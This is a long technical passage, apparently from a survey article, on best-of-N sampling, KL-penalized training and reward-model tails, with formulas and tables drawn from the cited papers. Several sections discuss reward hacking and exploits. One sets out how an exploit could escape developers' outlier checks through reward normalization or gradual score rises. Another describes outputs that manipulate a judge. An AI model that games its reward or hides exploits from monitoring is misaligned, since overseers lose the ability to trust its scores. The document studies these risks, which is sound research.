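Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements predict whether a limit on N will help. They chose a limit on half of the data and checked it on the other half, then scored each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a predictor, the accuracy of the top-scoring responses scored 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the scores in the upper tail scored 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59, so it was no better than guessing. The shape of the score distribution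 does not show whether the high-scoring responses are good or bad, and a long tail is harmless if it contains the best answers.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this directly by separating the scores of correct and incorrect answers. If the base policy is correct with probability p, then N draws contain about Np correct and N(1−p) incorrect answers. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. A second draw helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For large N, the result depends on which group has the longer upper tail.

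Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect answers. The highest of N Gaussian draws is roughly μ + σ√(2·log N), so a larger σ eventually outweighs a lower mean. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover

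N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The means and variances that Yano and colleagues report give very different crossovers. When the RAMO reward model scores Llama-3-8B's answers to grade-school problems, correct answers have mean −2.8 and variance 0.49, and incorrect ones have mean −4 and variance 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.48, so N* is about 22. When the Skywork Llama-8B reward model scores Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems, correct answers have mean 0.29 and variance 42, and incorrect ones have mean −6.1 and variance 48. The standard deviations differ by less than a tenth as much as the means, so N* is around 10^44. Rounding in the published variances makes that exponent uncertain by more than ten, but N* is still far beyond any sampling budget.

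The formula gives only a rough scale, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. With the RAMO figures and p = 1/2, integrating over the two Gaussians gives a peak accuracy of 75% near N = 7. Accuracy is still 71% at N = 22 and falls below the base policy's 50% a little after N = 200.

So best-of-N can do worse than random choice at an ordinary N even when every distribution involved is Gaussian. The theorems about light tails do not rule this out because they assume that errors are independent of true value, which is false when errors spread more widely on incorrect answers. Conversely, if the scores have a heavy tail but correct answers dominate it, accuracy keeps improving as N grows.

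Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored all the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The table gives the accuracy for four of the reward models, over all cases and over those they class as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
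|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy kept rising for all four, although the Gaussian condition for an eventual decline (a higher mean for correct answers, a larger variance for incorrect ones) held in 71% of the problem instances examined. In many of these, the crossover may lie far beyond 8,192, or the scores may not be Gaussian that far out. The severe declines in the last column partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. The pool of 10,000 responses is also small for the largest N, because 8,192 draws include its single top-scoring response more than half the time. The right-hand columns therefore depend heavily on whether that one response per problem happens to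 be correct.

Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop sampling. They fit two Gaussians to the scores seen so far, treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stop once N passes the estimated crossover. With the smallest Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 draws, the rule cut the number of samples by 28% and left overall accuracy at 37.3%. On the hacking cases it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, so it avoided only part of the decline.

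### How training can climb

Reinforcement learning does not have best-of-N's limit on probability ratios, because each round of training samples from a policy that earlier rounds have already changed. But it cannot move directly to the tilted optimum π*. Khalaf and colleagues explain that drawing even one token from π* is impractical because the next token's probability depends on the rewards of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

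Training relies on sampled responses. In the common form that *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the program samples a response, computes an advantage (a normalized measure of how good its reward is), and raises or lowers the probability of the response's tokens accordingly. An output that the policy never samples has no direct influence on training, however large its reward. A run that samples ten million responses from the base policy has only a 0.1% chance of encountering an event of probability 10^(−10).

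Intermediate rewards can make extreme sequences much easier to reach. Suppose an output earns an extreme reward only if it has ten unusual features, each of which the base policy produces independently with probability 1%. The combination has probability 10^(−20), so a policy that always produces it is 46 nats from π0, however training reaches it. If only the full combination earns a reward, the base policy needs about 10^20 samples to find it once. If each feature earns some reward by itself, about one response in ten contains at least one rewarded feature, and training can make all ten common after perhaps thousands of samples.

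Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the reward for each feature must be about 4.6β for the optimal policy to include it half of the time. If only the full combination is rewarded, its reward must be about 46β, which is the same reward per nat. The optimal policy therefore depends on the total reward for these features, but training also needs to sample successive improvements. The string worth a billion points gets most of the probability under the optimal policy at any ordinary β, but a training run will almost certainly never find it unless similar strings also score well.

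*SAGE* (2026) argues that KL-penalized training concentrates on outputs the base policy already favors and leaves rarely sampled lines of reasoning effectively out of reach. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which makes the new policy a reweighted version of the old one. But reweighting can strongly favor a rare output, since at β = 0.1 a reward of 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000 relative to an output with reward 0. A better explanation is that such outputs are hard to sample in the first place.

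There is some evidence that training amplifies rare choices once it samples them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards substantially changes the model's behavior at only a small set of tokens, most of which have low probability. These tokens produce the largest gradients, and the paper finds that they are essential to the improvement in reasoning. A low-probability token is still far more common than an extreme sequence, but a sequence that combines many such tokens can be extremely rare.

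### Small steps and long distances

Many training methods limit how far the policy can move in one update. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post, suggests that this makes a model less likely to do something extremely unexpected because it predicts a high reward. Such limits make sudden jumps harder, but the policy can still move far over many updates. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* notes that some methods drop the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy and rely on clipping each update, which keeps the policy close only to its latest version.

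When a distribution moves in many small steps in one direction, its divergence from the original grows faster than the sum of the steps' divergences. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a step of 0.01 nats can shift the mean by 0.14. One hundred such steps shift it by 14 and put the final distribution 100 nats from the original, although the steps' divergences sum to only 1 nat.

For language models, the divergence between whole responses also grows with length, because it is a sum over tokens (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). The sum can be large even if the models usually agree. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that a base model and its trained counterpart are typically close at most positions and differ greatly at a few.

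If the average divergence is 0.001 nats per token, a 10,000-token response diverges by 10 nats in total, about as much as best-of-60,000 sampling. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats, and best-of-N would need about 10^44 draws to match it. A long response can therefore diverge more than any sampling experiment could, even when the per-token average is small.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes a popular way to implement the KL penalty, which computes a KL gradient at each token and adds up the results. Each term treats the preceding text as fixed, so the sum omits each token's effect on the text that follows. If an unusual opening leads to a region where the policy departs far from π0, this gradient does not penalize the opening for that departure. Training therefore does not exactly follow the gradient of the penalized objective and may not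 end at π*.

### Would anyone notice?

The reader who expected developers to catch extreme outputs as outliers reasoned that training has to sample some of these outputs before it can reinforce them. The reader saw one speculative exception, a model that has come to pursue its reward signal as a goal. Such a model might work out the reward function and produce an extreme output without having produced one in training.

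In response, the author changed the claim to say that observers might find it "difficult", rather than "impossible", to recognize such a policy from its actions. As an example of future training that people could not observe, the author described an agent that simulates situations internally and reinforces its own behavior in them. Developers would then have no record of the rewards.

For current training methods, the reader's argument is convincing when the exploit is a single rare jump, but its strength depends on what developers log. Some algorithms, including GRPO, subtract the mean reward of a group of responses and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 responses gets a reward and the others get nothing, its normalized reward is about 3.9 whether the raw reward was 100 or a billion. Developers would notice the exploit immediately in the raw rewards, but in the normalized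 ones it would look like any other success. Normalization also weakens the exploit, because a larger raw reward no longer gives the response more influence on the update.

An exploit that raises scores gradually is harder to detect. In the example with ten features, no response has to score far above the others in its batch, because the whole distribution of scores moves up together. Developers also hope to see scores rise steadily during training, so a test for outliers would not distinguish the exploit from real improvement. They would have to check the true value of high-scoring responses without relying on the reward model.

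## Do the few highest-scoring sequences behave as the theory predicts?

If errors are independent of true value, the theory predicts results well for any ordinary amount of optimization, because the optimized policy still spreads its probability over an enormous number of sequences. When optimization pushes the policy close to the highest score in a finite set, the policy may produce only one text, and the theory then gives a probability distribution for that text's true value instead of an average. Real errors depend on true value, which is a more serious problem because it can make the highest-scoring outputs worse than ordinary ones even when every tail is light.

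### Random scores for every sequence

Suppose the base policy π0 gives equal probability to M sequences, and each sequence's true value V and error X are random, independent of each other and of every other sequence's values. The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced a model of this kind, the random energy model, in 1980 to study disordered materials. It has a huge number of states with independent Gaussian energies, and at temperature T the system occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T). Replacing negative energy with reward and T with the KL penalty coefficient β gives exponential tilting.

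Derrida's model has a critical temperature, below which the system freezes into a few states. The same happens to a tilted policy. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation s, tilting raises the mean reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²) nats. But with M equally likely sequences, no policy can be more than log M nats from π0. The tilt reaches that limit at

β_c = s / √(2·log M),

which is about 0.0104 for M = 10^2000 and s = 1.

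At β = 0.1, the divergence is 50 nats and the policy still spreads over roughly 10^1978 sequences. The average V over so many sequences is practically certain to match the theoretical average. Below β_c, a handful of the highest-scoring sequences have most of the probability. Two outputs sampled from the policy are then identical with an average probability of 1 − β/β_c, which is one half at β = β_c/2.

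Best-of-N is even further from freezing, because it mostly returns one of the top M/N sequences. For best-of-1,000, that still leaves about 10^1997 candidates. Repeated runs return different texts, and their average V follows the theory.

Real base policies are far from uniform, so they reach the single-text stage at fewer nats. If a policy's next-token choices have an average entropy of 1 nat, it has about e^400, or 10^174, typical 400-token responses, and freezing among them begins at around 400 nats. For a multiple-choice question with four plausible answers, freezing begins at around log 4, or 1.4 nats, and best-of-10 will usually return the same answer every time.

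### What is the winner worth?

Let V be a standard Gaussian. For the single highest-scoring sequence, the table compares standard Gaussian errors with Pareto errors that have exponent 2 and minimum 1.

| Sequences M | Gaussian error: winner's average V | Chance that V is below the base average | Pareto error: winner's average V | Chance that V is below the base average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 47% |
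| One million | 3.4 | 0.0001% | 0.003 | 49.9% |
| 10^2000 | 68 | practically zero | practically zero | 50% |

For Gaussian errors, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share of a high score that comes from true value as Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is one half here. The winner's V varies around half its score with a standard deviation of about 0.7, however large M is. This variation matters less as the score rises, and the chance that the winner's V is below average is exactly 1/(M + 1).

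With Pareto errors, the winner's error is on the order of √M and provides almost no information about V. The winner's V is then roughly one random draw from the base distribution, with a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation below average. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues is correct for this model, since the average V of high-scoring outputs does return to the base average. But a policy that always writes the winning text gets only that text's V, which may be much higher or lower than the base average.

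Averaging over prompts restores the theoretical result if the highest-scoring sequences for different prompts are independent. Over 1,000 prompts, the average V of these sequences would then usually be within about 0.06 of the base average. If the same exploit produces the highest score on every prompt, the average is no more reliable than a single draw.

The comparison with the base policy also relies on equal weights. Unlimited optimization selects the highest-scoring string, however improbable it was under π0. In the example above, only 10^174 of the 10^2000 possible strings are typical responses. If the highest-scoring string were a random draw from all of them, it would almost certainly be gibberish, with a true value far below that of an ordinary response.

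*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a general model around this difference. It compares a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's goals with a capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to those goals. In the paper's example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that maximize it. Both robots' behavior is random with respect to the designer's goals, but the first robot is harmless because it lacks the competence to reach most outcomes.

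They also calculate how much a proxy must encode about the true reward for an agent that maximizes it to do well, assuming rewards are independent across outcomes. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach it with some probability. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent can reach one outcome in a million, and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time. The proxy must then contain at least 5.5 million bits of information about which outcomes are safe. The choice itself requires about 5.5 bits, which is multiplied by a million because nobody knows in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

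### The scoring system sets the ceiling

The random model also predicts how high the scores go. The maximum of 10^2000 standard Gaussian draws is about 96. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the maximum is about 10^1000, far above the largest number the standard 64-bit format can hold, which is about 1.8 × 10^308. The 32-bit format would overflow with only about 10^77 sequences. A power law therefore cannot continue across the whole set of sequences. The cutoff must come from the scoring system, because the number of sequences would allow far higher scores.

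Even the Gaussian figure is too high for some reward models. If the final vector has 4,096 entries and points in a random direction, the earlier bound limits scores to 64 standard deviations. The highest score among 10^2000 random directions would be about 60 standard deviations, so the Gaussian approximation fails for the highest-scoring sequences.

Truncating the error distribution can reverse the conclusion about the winner. Suppose the Pareto error is truncated at one million and V is still Gaussian. Among a billion sequences, the largest error is typically around 40,000, so the truncation hardly matters and the winner's V is a random draw. Among 10^2000 sequences, about 2 × 10^1982 have an error within 1 of the maximum, and the best V among those is about 95.5. Any other sequence's error can be larger by at most 1, so the winner's V is at least 94.5, close to the highest V of any sequence.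 If N could grow without limit, best-of-N would first improve V, then lose the gain, and begin to improve V again at around N = 10^18.

A fixed KL penalty avoids the middle stage. Because V and X are independent, the tilt acts on each separately, and at β = 0.1 it raises the average V by 10 standard deviations for any bounded error distribution. The total divergence is about 92 nats, far below log M, so the average is reliable. Capping the divergence at 0.00128 nats corresponds to a β near 50,000 and raises the average V by only 0.00002 standard deviations. In this model, catastrophic Goodhart is a danger when the cap is small or when selection uses a moderate N.

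These good results depend entirely on V being independent of the error. The argument assumes that V varies among texts with near-maximal errors exactly as it does among ordinary texts, and that some of these high-error texts are 95 standard deviations better than average. A text whose huge error comes from a flaw in the reward model is unlikely to be that good.

### One exploit in many wordings

Texts that say nearly the same thing usually get similar scores, so the scores of 10^2000 sequences are not 10^2000 independent draws. Marklund and colleagues analyze an extreme case, in which all outcomes in a group share the same true reward and rewards are independent between groups. Suppose V and X both work this way and the texts form a million equally likely groups. The highest of a million standard Gaussian scores is about 4.9, compared with 96 for 10^2000 independent scores. The highest-scoring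 group has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, compared with 4,605 for one of its texts, and best-of-N has an even chance of finding the group with about 700,000 draws.

Grouping thus lowers the top score but makes it much easier to reach. All texts in the winning group share the same true value, so a policy can write a different text every time and still depend on a single draw of V, and counting distinct outputs would not reveal this dependence.

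In a less extreme example, content accounts for 90% of the variance in scores and wording for 10%, with a million possible contents and 10^1994 wordings of each. Under tilting, the policy concentrates on the best content by a total divergence of about 15 nats, when β is about 0.18. After that, only the choice of wording can raise the score, and it eventually contributes up to 30 points, compared with 4.6 from content. If true value depends only on content, it stops improving at about 15 nats while the score keeps rising.

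The Python programming results of Gui and colleagues provide some evidence of shared exploits. Six reward models favored incorrect programs, and for all six, the high-scoring incorrect programs were more likely than other incorrect programs to be valid Python and to come with explanatory prose. These are correlations in one shared set of responses, so they don't prove that the features caused the high scores. The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four responses that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest out of 32 were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

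### Does the random model fit measured results?

A model with independent Gaussian rewards can describe average results surprisingly well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use one to study how the amount of preference data limits what optimization can achieve. They prove that with n pairwise comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

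σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit on the gain is the Gaussian bound for a given divergence. The second comes from the number of relevant responses in the data. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt, and because rewards are independent, the data provide no information about any other response. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pn Gaussian draws. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, this limit is 3.6σ, and a thousand times more data raises it only to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about log(pn), because a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy.

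The experiments testing the formula used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 600 responses each. The formula predicts growth with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This explained 97% to 99% of the variance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The prediction held for both best-of-N and tilting, and with noisy preferences.

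The experiment supports the random model for averages over sampled responses, but it cannot test the few highest-scoring sequences out of 10^2000. A rare exploit could dominate among those sequences without having affected any of the averages.

### When the error depends on true value

If the error X is independent of the true value V, an output with a higher V is at least as likely to reach any given score. Any method that favors higher scores, including best-of-N and exponential tilting, therefore keeps the average V at or above the base policy's average, regardless of the tails. If the average V falls below that level, X and V must be dependent. In the programming results, best-of-32 was less accurate than a single random response for three reward models, so their errors must have depended on correctness for at least some problems.

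One critic, responding to an early version of the theorems, argued that independence is implausible because a proxy may be excellent in its ordinary domain but unrelated to true value, or even opposed to it, elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert's opinion of a research plan is normally informative, but not if the plan is superhumanly manipulative.

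A small calculation shows that this objection does not depend on heavy tails. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard Gaussian scores, and one output in a billion manipulates the judge. These manipulative outputs are worthless, but their scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. About half of the outputs that score above 7.3 are then manipulative, as are nearly all of those above 9. Scores above 7.3 have a surprisal of about 29 nats, so best-of-N would almost never find such an output, but reinforcement learning might.

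In reply to similar criticism, the researchers who proved the theorems said they had assumed independence to isolate the effect of noise. They thought failures outside the ordinary domain were more important overall, but knew of no simple assumption about dependence that would let them derive results. They also expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions.

Their later counterexample, described earlier, shows how hard it is to find such assumptions. In it, only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors. The highest-scoring of 1,000 sequences then has an average V of about 0.4, compared with 1.4 if every output has an independent error of variance 4. With 10^2000 sequences, the average is 0.98 in the counterexample and 43 with independent errors.

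Gui and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let V be bounded, and let the error be Gaussian with a standard deviation σ(V) that depends on V. The log-probability that an output with true value v gets an extreme score s is approximately

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)².

The first term, which grows as s², depends on the standard deviation but not on true value. True value appears in the second term, which grows only in proportion to s. When scores are high enough, the top sequence therefore comes from whichever level of V has the largest error variance. If that level is below average, best-of-N does worse than random choice.

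They simulated this with true value V uniform between −1.73 and 1.73. When errors were larger for better outputs, true value kept rising up to N = 512 at all six correlations between score and true value. When errors were larger for worse outputs, true value declined at four of the six. It peaked at N = 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and at N = 32 for a correlation of 0.8. The largest decline was 1.94, more than the highest possible V, so best-of-512 did worse than random choice. In one of the cases where true value declined, the score ranked a better output above a worse one 83% of the time.

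A Gaussian error that depended on V in the wrong way made selection harmful within 512 draws, whereas a Pareto error that is independent of V can at worst cancel the benefit of selection on average.

### Overoptimization in reward models

The best-known measurements of declining true value come from Gao and colleagues. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the standard of true value. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

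The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the base policy's gold score set to zero, they fitted

- best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

with different constants a and b for each method. Larger proxies had a smaller b for both, and so a weaker decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. According to the formula, best-of-N returns to the base policy's level at four times the divergence of its peak.

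*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality was measured by win rates judged by GPT-4, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. The decline therefore also occurs in systems without an explicit reward model.

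Gao and colleagues recognized that independent Gaussian errors cannot explain a decline in the gold score, because with such errors it would rise steadily with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to "extremal Goodhart", in which optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

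Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and true value. They suggest a compatible mechanism, in which a policy that optimizes for large errors may activate features of the reward model that are associated with bad outputs. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

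Independent heavy-tailed errors also make the gold score rise and then partly fall, so only a fall below the base policy's level would rule them out. The fitted formulas predict such a fall, but they also predict that the gold score falls forever, which is impossible on a finite set of texts. They describe the measured range and cannot show where optimization ends.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

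Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy, but this gives little protection against rare errors. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every output correctly except for a set of worthless ones, which it scores 5. If the base policy produces these worthless outputs with total probability one in a billion, the model's average error is 0.000000005. At β = 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies their probability by e^50 and that of any other output by at most e^10, before normalization. The worthless outputs are then over 200 million times as likely as all the others together, so the tilted policy loses nearly all true value.

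Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning the optimized policy is nearly as good as the best one. But for any fixed average error, however small, some data distributions allow high regret, even when the policy is penalized for moving away from a reference policy.

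Both statements hold on a finite set of outputs. Every output that the base policy can produce has positive probability, so a small enough average error guarantees a small error on each one. But ruling out an error of 1 on an output with probability 10^−2000 requires an average error below 10^−2000. Even the exploit in the example, which has a probability of one in a billion, would be missed 99.9% of the time by a test on a million sampled responses.

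## How can the tail be measured, and what have measurements of reward models found?

Researchers measure a reward's tail by drawing outputs from the base policy π0, scoring them and examining the highest scores. A sample of n outputs contains almost no information about events with a probability far below 1/n. In most published measurements, reward model scores look light-tailed over the range that sampling covers. Methods for estimating much smaller probabilities exist, but their developers have tested them mainly on events other than high rewards, and often on very small models.

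### Plots and the Hill estimator

A log-survival plot estimates the surprisal curve from a sample. If the n scores are sorted from highest to lowest, a share i/n of the sample scores at least as high as the i-th score, so log(n/i) estimates the surprisal of reaching it. When these estimates are plotted against the score, the curve flattens if the tail is heavy. If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the score instead, a power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

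A quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, compares the sorted scores with the values that a reference distribution would typically produce. The points lie on a straight line if the sample and the reference differ only by a shift and a change of scale. If the reference is Gaussian, a heavier upper tail bends the right-hand end upward. If the reference is exponential, the horizontal axis is the surprisal, so the plot is a log-survival plot with its axes swapped. Its slope is the extra reward per extra nat of surprisal, which keeps rising for a heavy tail and falls for a Gaussian one.

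The Hill estimator assumes a power law and estimates its shape parameter ξ, the reciprocal of the exponent. If scores above a threshold s follow a power law with exponent α, then log(score/s) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator takes the k highest scores x1, …, xk, uses the next-highest score as s, and averages:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · [log(x1/s) + … + log(xk/s)].

Suppose the five highest scores are 12, 8, 6.5, 5.5 and 5. With k = 4 and s = 5, the logarithms are 0.88, 0.47, 0.26 and 0.10. Their average is 0.43, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.3. The standard error is roughly ξ̂/√k, or 0.21 here, so the estimate is very imprecise. A larger k reduces that error but includes scores from outside the tail. Researchers therefore usually plot ξ̂ for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable. (Best-of-Tails applies the same formula to gaps from the maximum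 score, which measures something else.)

The estimate is easy to misread because light tails also give positive values. If k covers the top 1% of a large sample, a standard Gaussian gives about 0.13 and an exponential distribution about 0.18. These values fall toward zero slowly as the threshold rises. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed but also has ξ = 0, so an estimate that approaches zero doesn't prove that the tail is light.

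The result also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 to each of the five scores above lowers ξ̂ from 0.43 to 0.17. For a true power law, such a shift stops mattering at high enough thresholds, but a sample may not include scores that high. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the differences between scores, so their zero is arbitrary.

### Testing for a cutoff

If a power law has a maximum, the highest scores in a large sample fall short of what an uncut power law would predict. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska proposed a test based on this in 2006. Using the fitted exponent α̂, calculate how many scores an uncut power law would put above the highest observed one, x1:

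expected number = k · (s/x1)^α̂.

If a power law with no cutoff would be expected to put a certain number of samples in a range, the probability that it would put none there is about exp(−expected number). In the example, the expected number is 0.51 and the probability is 60%, so there is no sign of a cutoff. In 2016, Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes developed tests for a cutoff that apply to distributions that follow a power law only approximately, and only in the tail.

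The 2006 test detects a cutoff H at the 5% significance level once an uncut power law would be expected to put about three draws above H, because the chance of seeing none would then be e^(−3), or about 5%. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also use this expected number to separate soft from hard truncation. Detection takes about 30,000 draws for a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a maximum of 100, and about 3 × 10^18 for one with exponent 3 and a maximum of one million.

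If a language model has a length limit, its reward must have a maximum, so a test that finds no cutoff shows only that the maximum is too far out to affect a sample of that size. A test that rejects the uncut power law does not establish a power law with a cutoff, because any lighter tail also falls short of the power law's prediction. For example, a Gaussian has no maximum, but for 30,000 draws from one, the test with k = 300 typically gives a probability of about 2%.

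### Beyond one in n

Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* why sampling cannot measure very small probabilities. If an event's probability is far below 1/n, the estimate from n samples is almost always zero, whether the true value is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). If an event does not occur in n samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

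A set of n samples reaches a surprisal of about log n nats, which is 9.7 nats for 16,000 samples. Ten times as many samples add only 2.3 nats. Going further requires assuming a shape for the tail. The table shows three ways to extend a Gaussian sample beyond 9.7 nats, all with the same score and slope at that point. Scores are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Surprisal (nats) | Gaussian tail | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
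|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 51 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 26 | 1,250 |

The power law here has an exponent of about 16, so its tail would look very light in any sample of ordinary size. The choice of tail can determine what an optimized policy does. With β = 0.1, a separate event with a surprisal of 50 nats needs a score of about 10 to displace ordinary outputs whose scores are Gaussian. At that surprisal, the Gaussian curve gives a score just below the required level, while the other two curves give scores above it.

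A sample can also miss a feature that no smooth curve would predict. If one output in 100,000 contains an exploit, a sample of 16,000 outputs has an 85% chance of including no exploits.

### The experiments of 2024

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. (Their text once names Llama 7B-chat in place of Starling, but the plots are for Starling.) They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

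| Reward model and texts | Quantile plots | Hill estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | Close to Gaussian | Not reported | Light |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than Gaussian, with an outlier in the exponential plot | About 0.20 over part of the range, unstable elsewhere | Ambiguous |
| Starling, texts by Llama | Close to Gaussian; exponential plot bends downward | Never stabilizes | Light |

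Kwa and colleagues were right to call a Hill estimate of 0.20 consistent with a light tail, because an exponential distribution gives nearly the same value at the top 1%. If the tail were a power law, the estimate would mean an exponent of 5. They give more weight to the texts by Llama because Llama is a more realistic base policy than a random-token generator. The two sources can have quite different tails even under the same reward model. Sampling tokens uniformly gives every string of a given length the same probability, so nearly all of the sample is gibberish.

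The measurements with Llama pool texts with thousands of different openings, whereas a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately. If one opening in a thousand led to a heavy tail, the sample would contain only about 16 texts from such openings. Pooling Gaussians with different spreads can also produce a tail that looks heavier than that of any one of them.

The experiments measured the proxy reward U, while most of the theory concerns the error X. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too. They note that X and the true value V could both be heavy-tailed while U is not, but this requires very high errors to coincide with very low true values. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it cannot happen if X and V are independent.

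### The adversarial search

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also used a search that repeatedly changed a text's tokens to raise the score Starling gave it. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the base policy. Llama gave this string a log-probability of −1,339.7.

They then considered a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence from Llama is

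0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its gain in mean reward is 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329), or about 0.026. (The published formulas have minus signs where these results require plus signs.) This is a very poor trade. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best 1.6 outputs in every million.

The calculation shows that this one string is a bad exploit, but it gives little information about the tail. The total probability of all strings that score at least 2.24 determines the divergence. This string's probability is only a lower bound on that total, which can be vastly larger.

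Under Llama 2, the string has a negative log-probability of about 10.1 nats per token. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would give 10.4. The string is therefore hardly more likely under Llama 2 than random tokens. There are about 10^599 strings of this length. Suppose one in 10^22 of them scored at least as high and had a similar probability. Their total probability would be about one in 43,000, and a sample of 16,000 texts would probably contain none of them. A policy that wrote such strings 1% of the time would then diverge from Llama 2 by only 0.05 nats instead of 13.35.

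Even in that case, the gain in mean reward would be only 0.026. A search designed to maximize the score raised it by only about 2.6, which is more reassuring, but strings the search did not try could still have enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues say that they cannot rule out a reward heavy-tailed enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart, and that stronger optimization methods would provide better evidence.

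### Heavy tails on purpose

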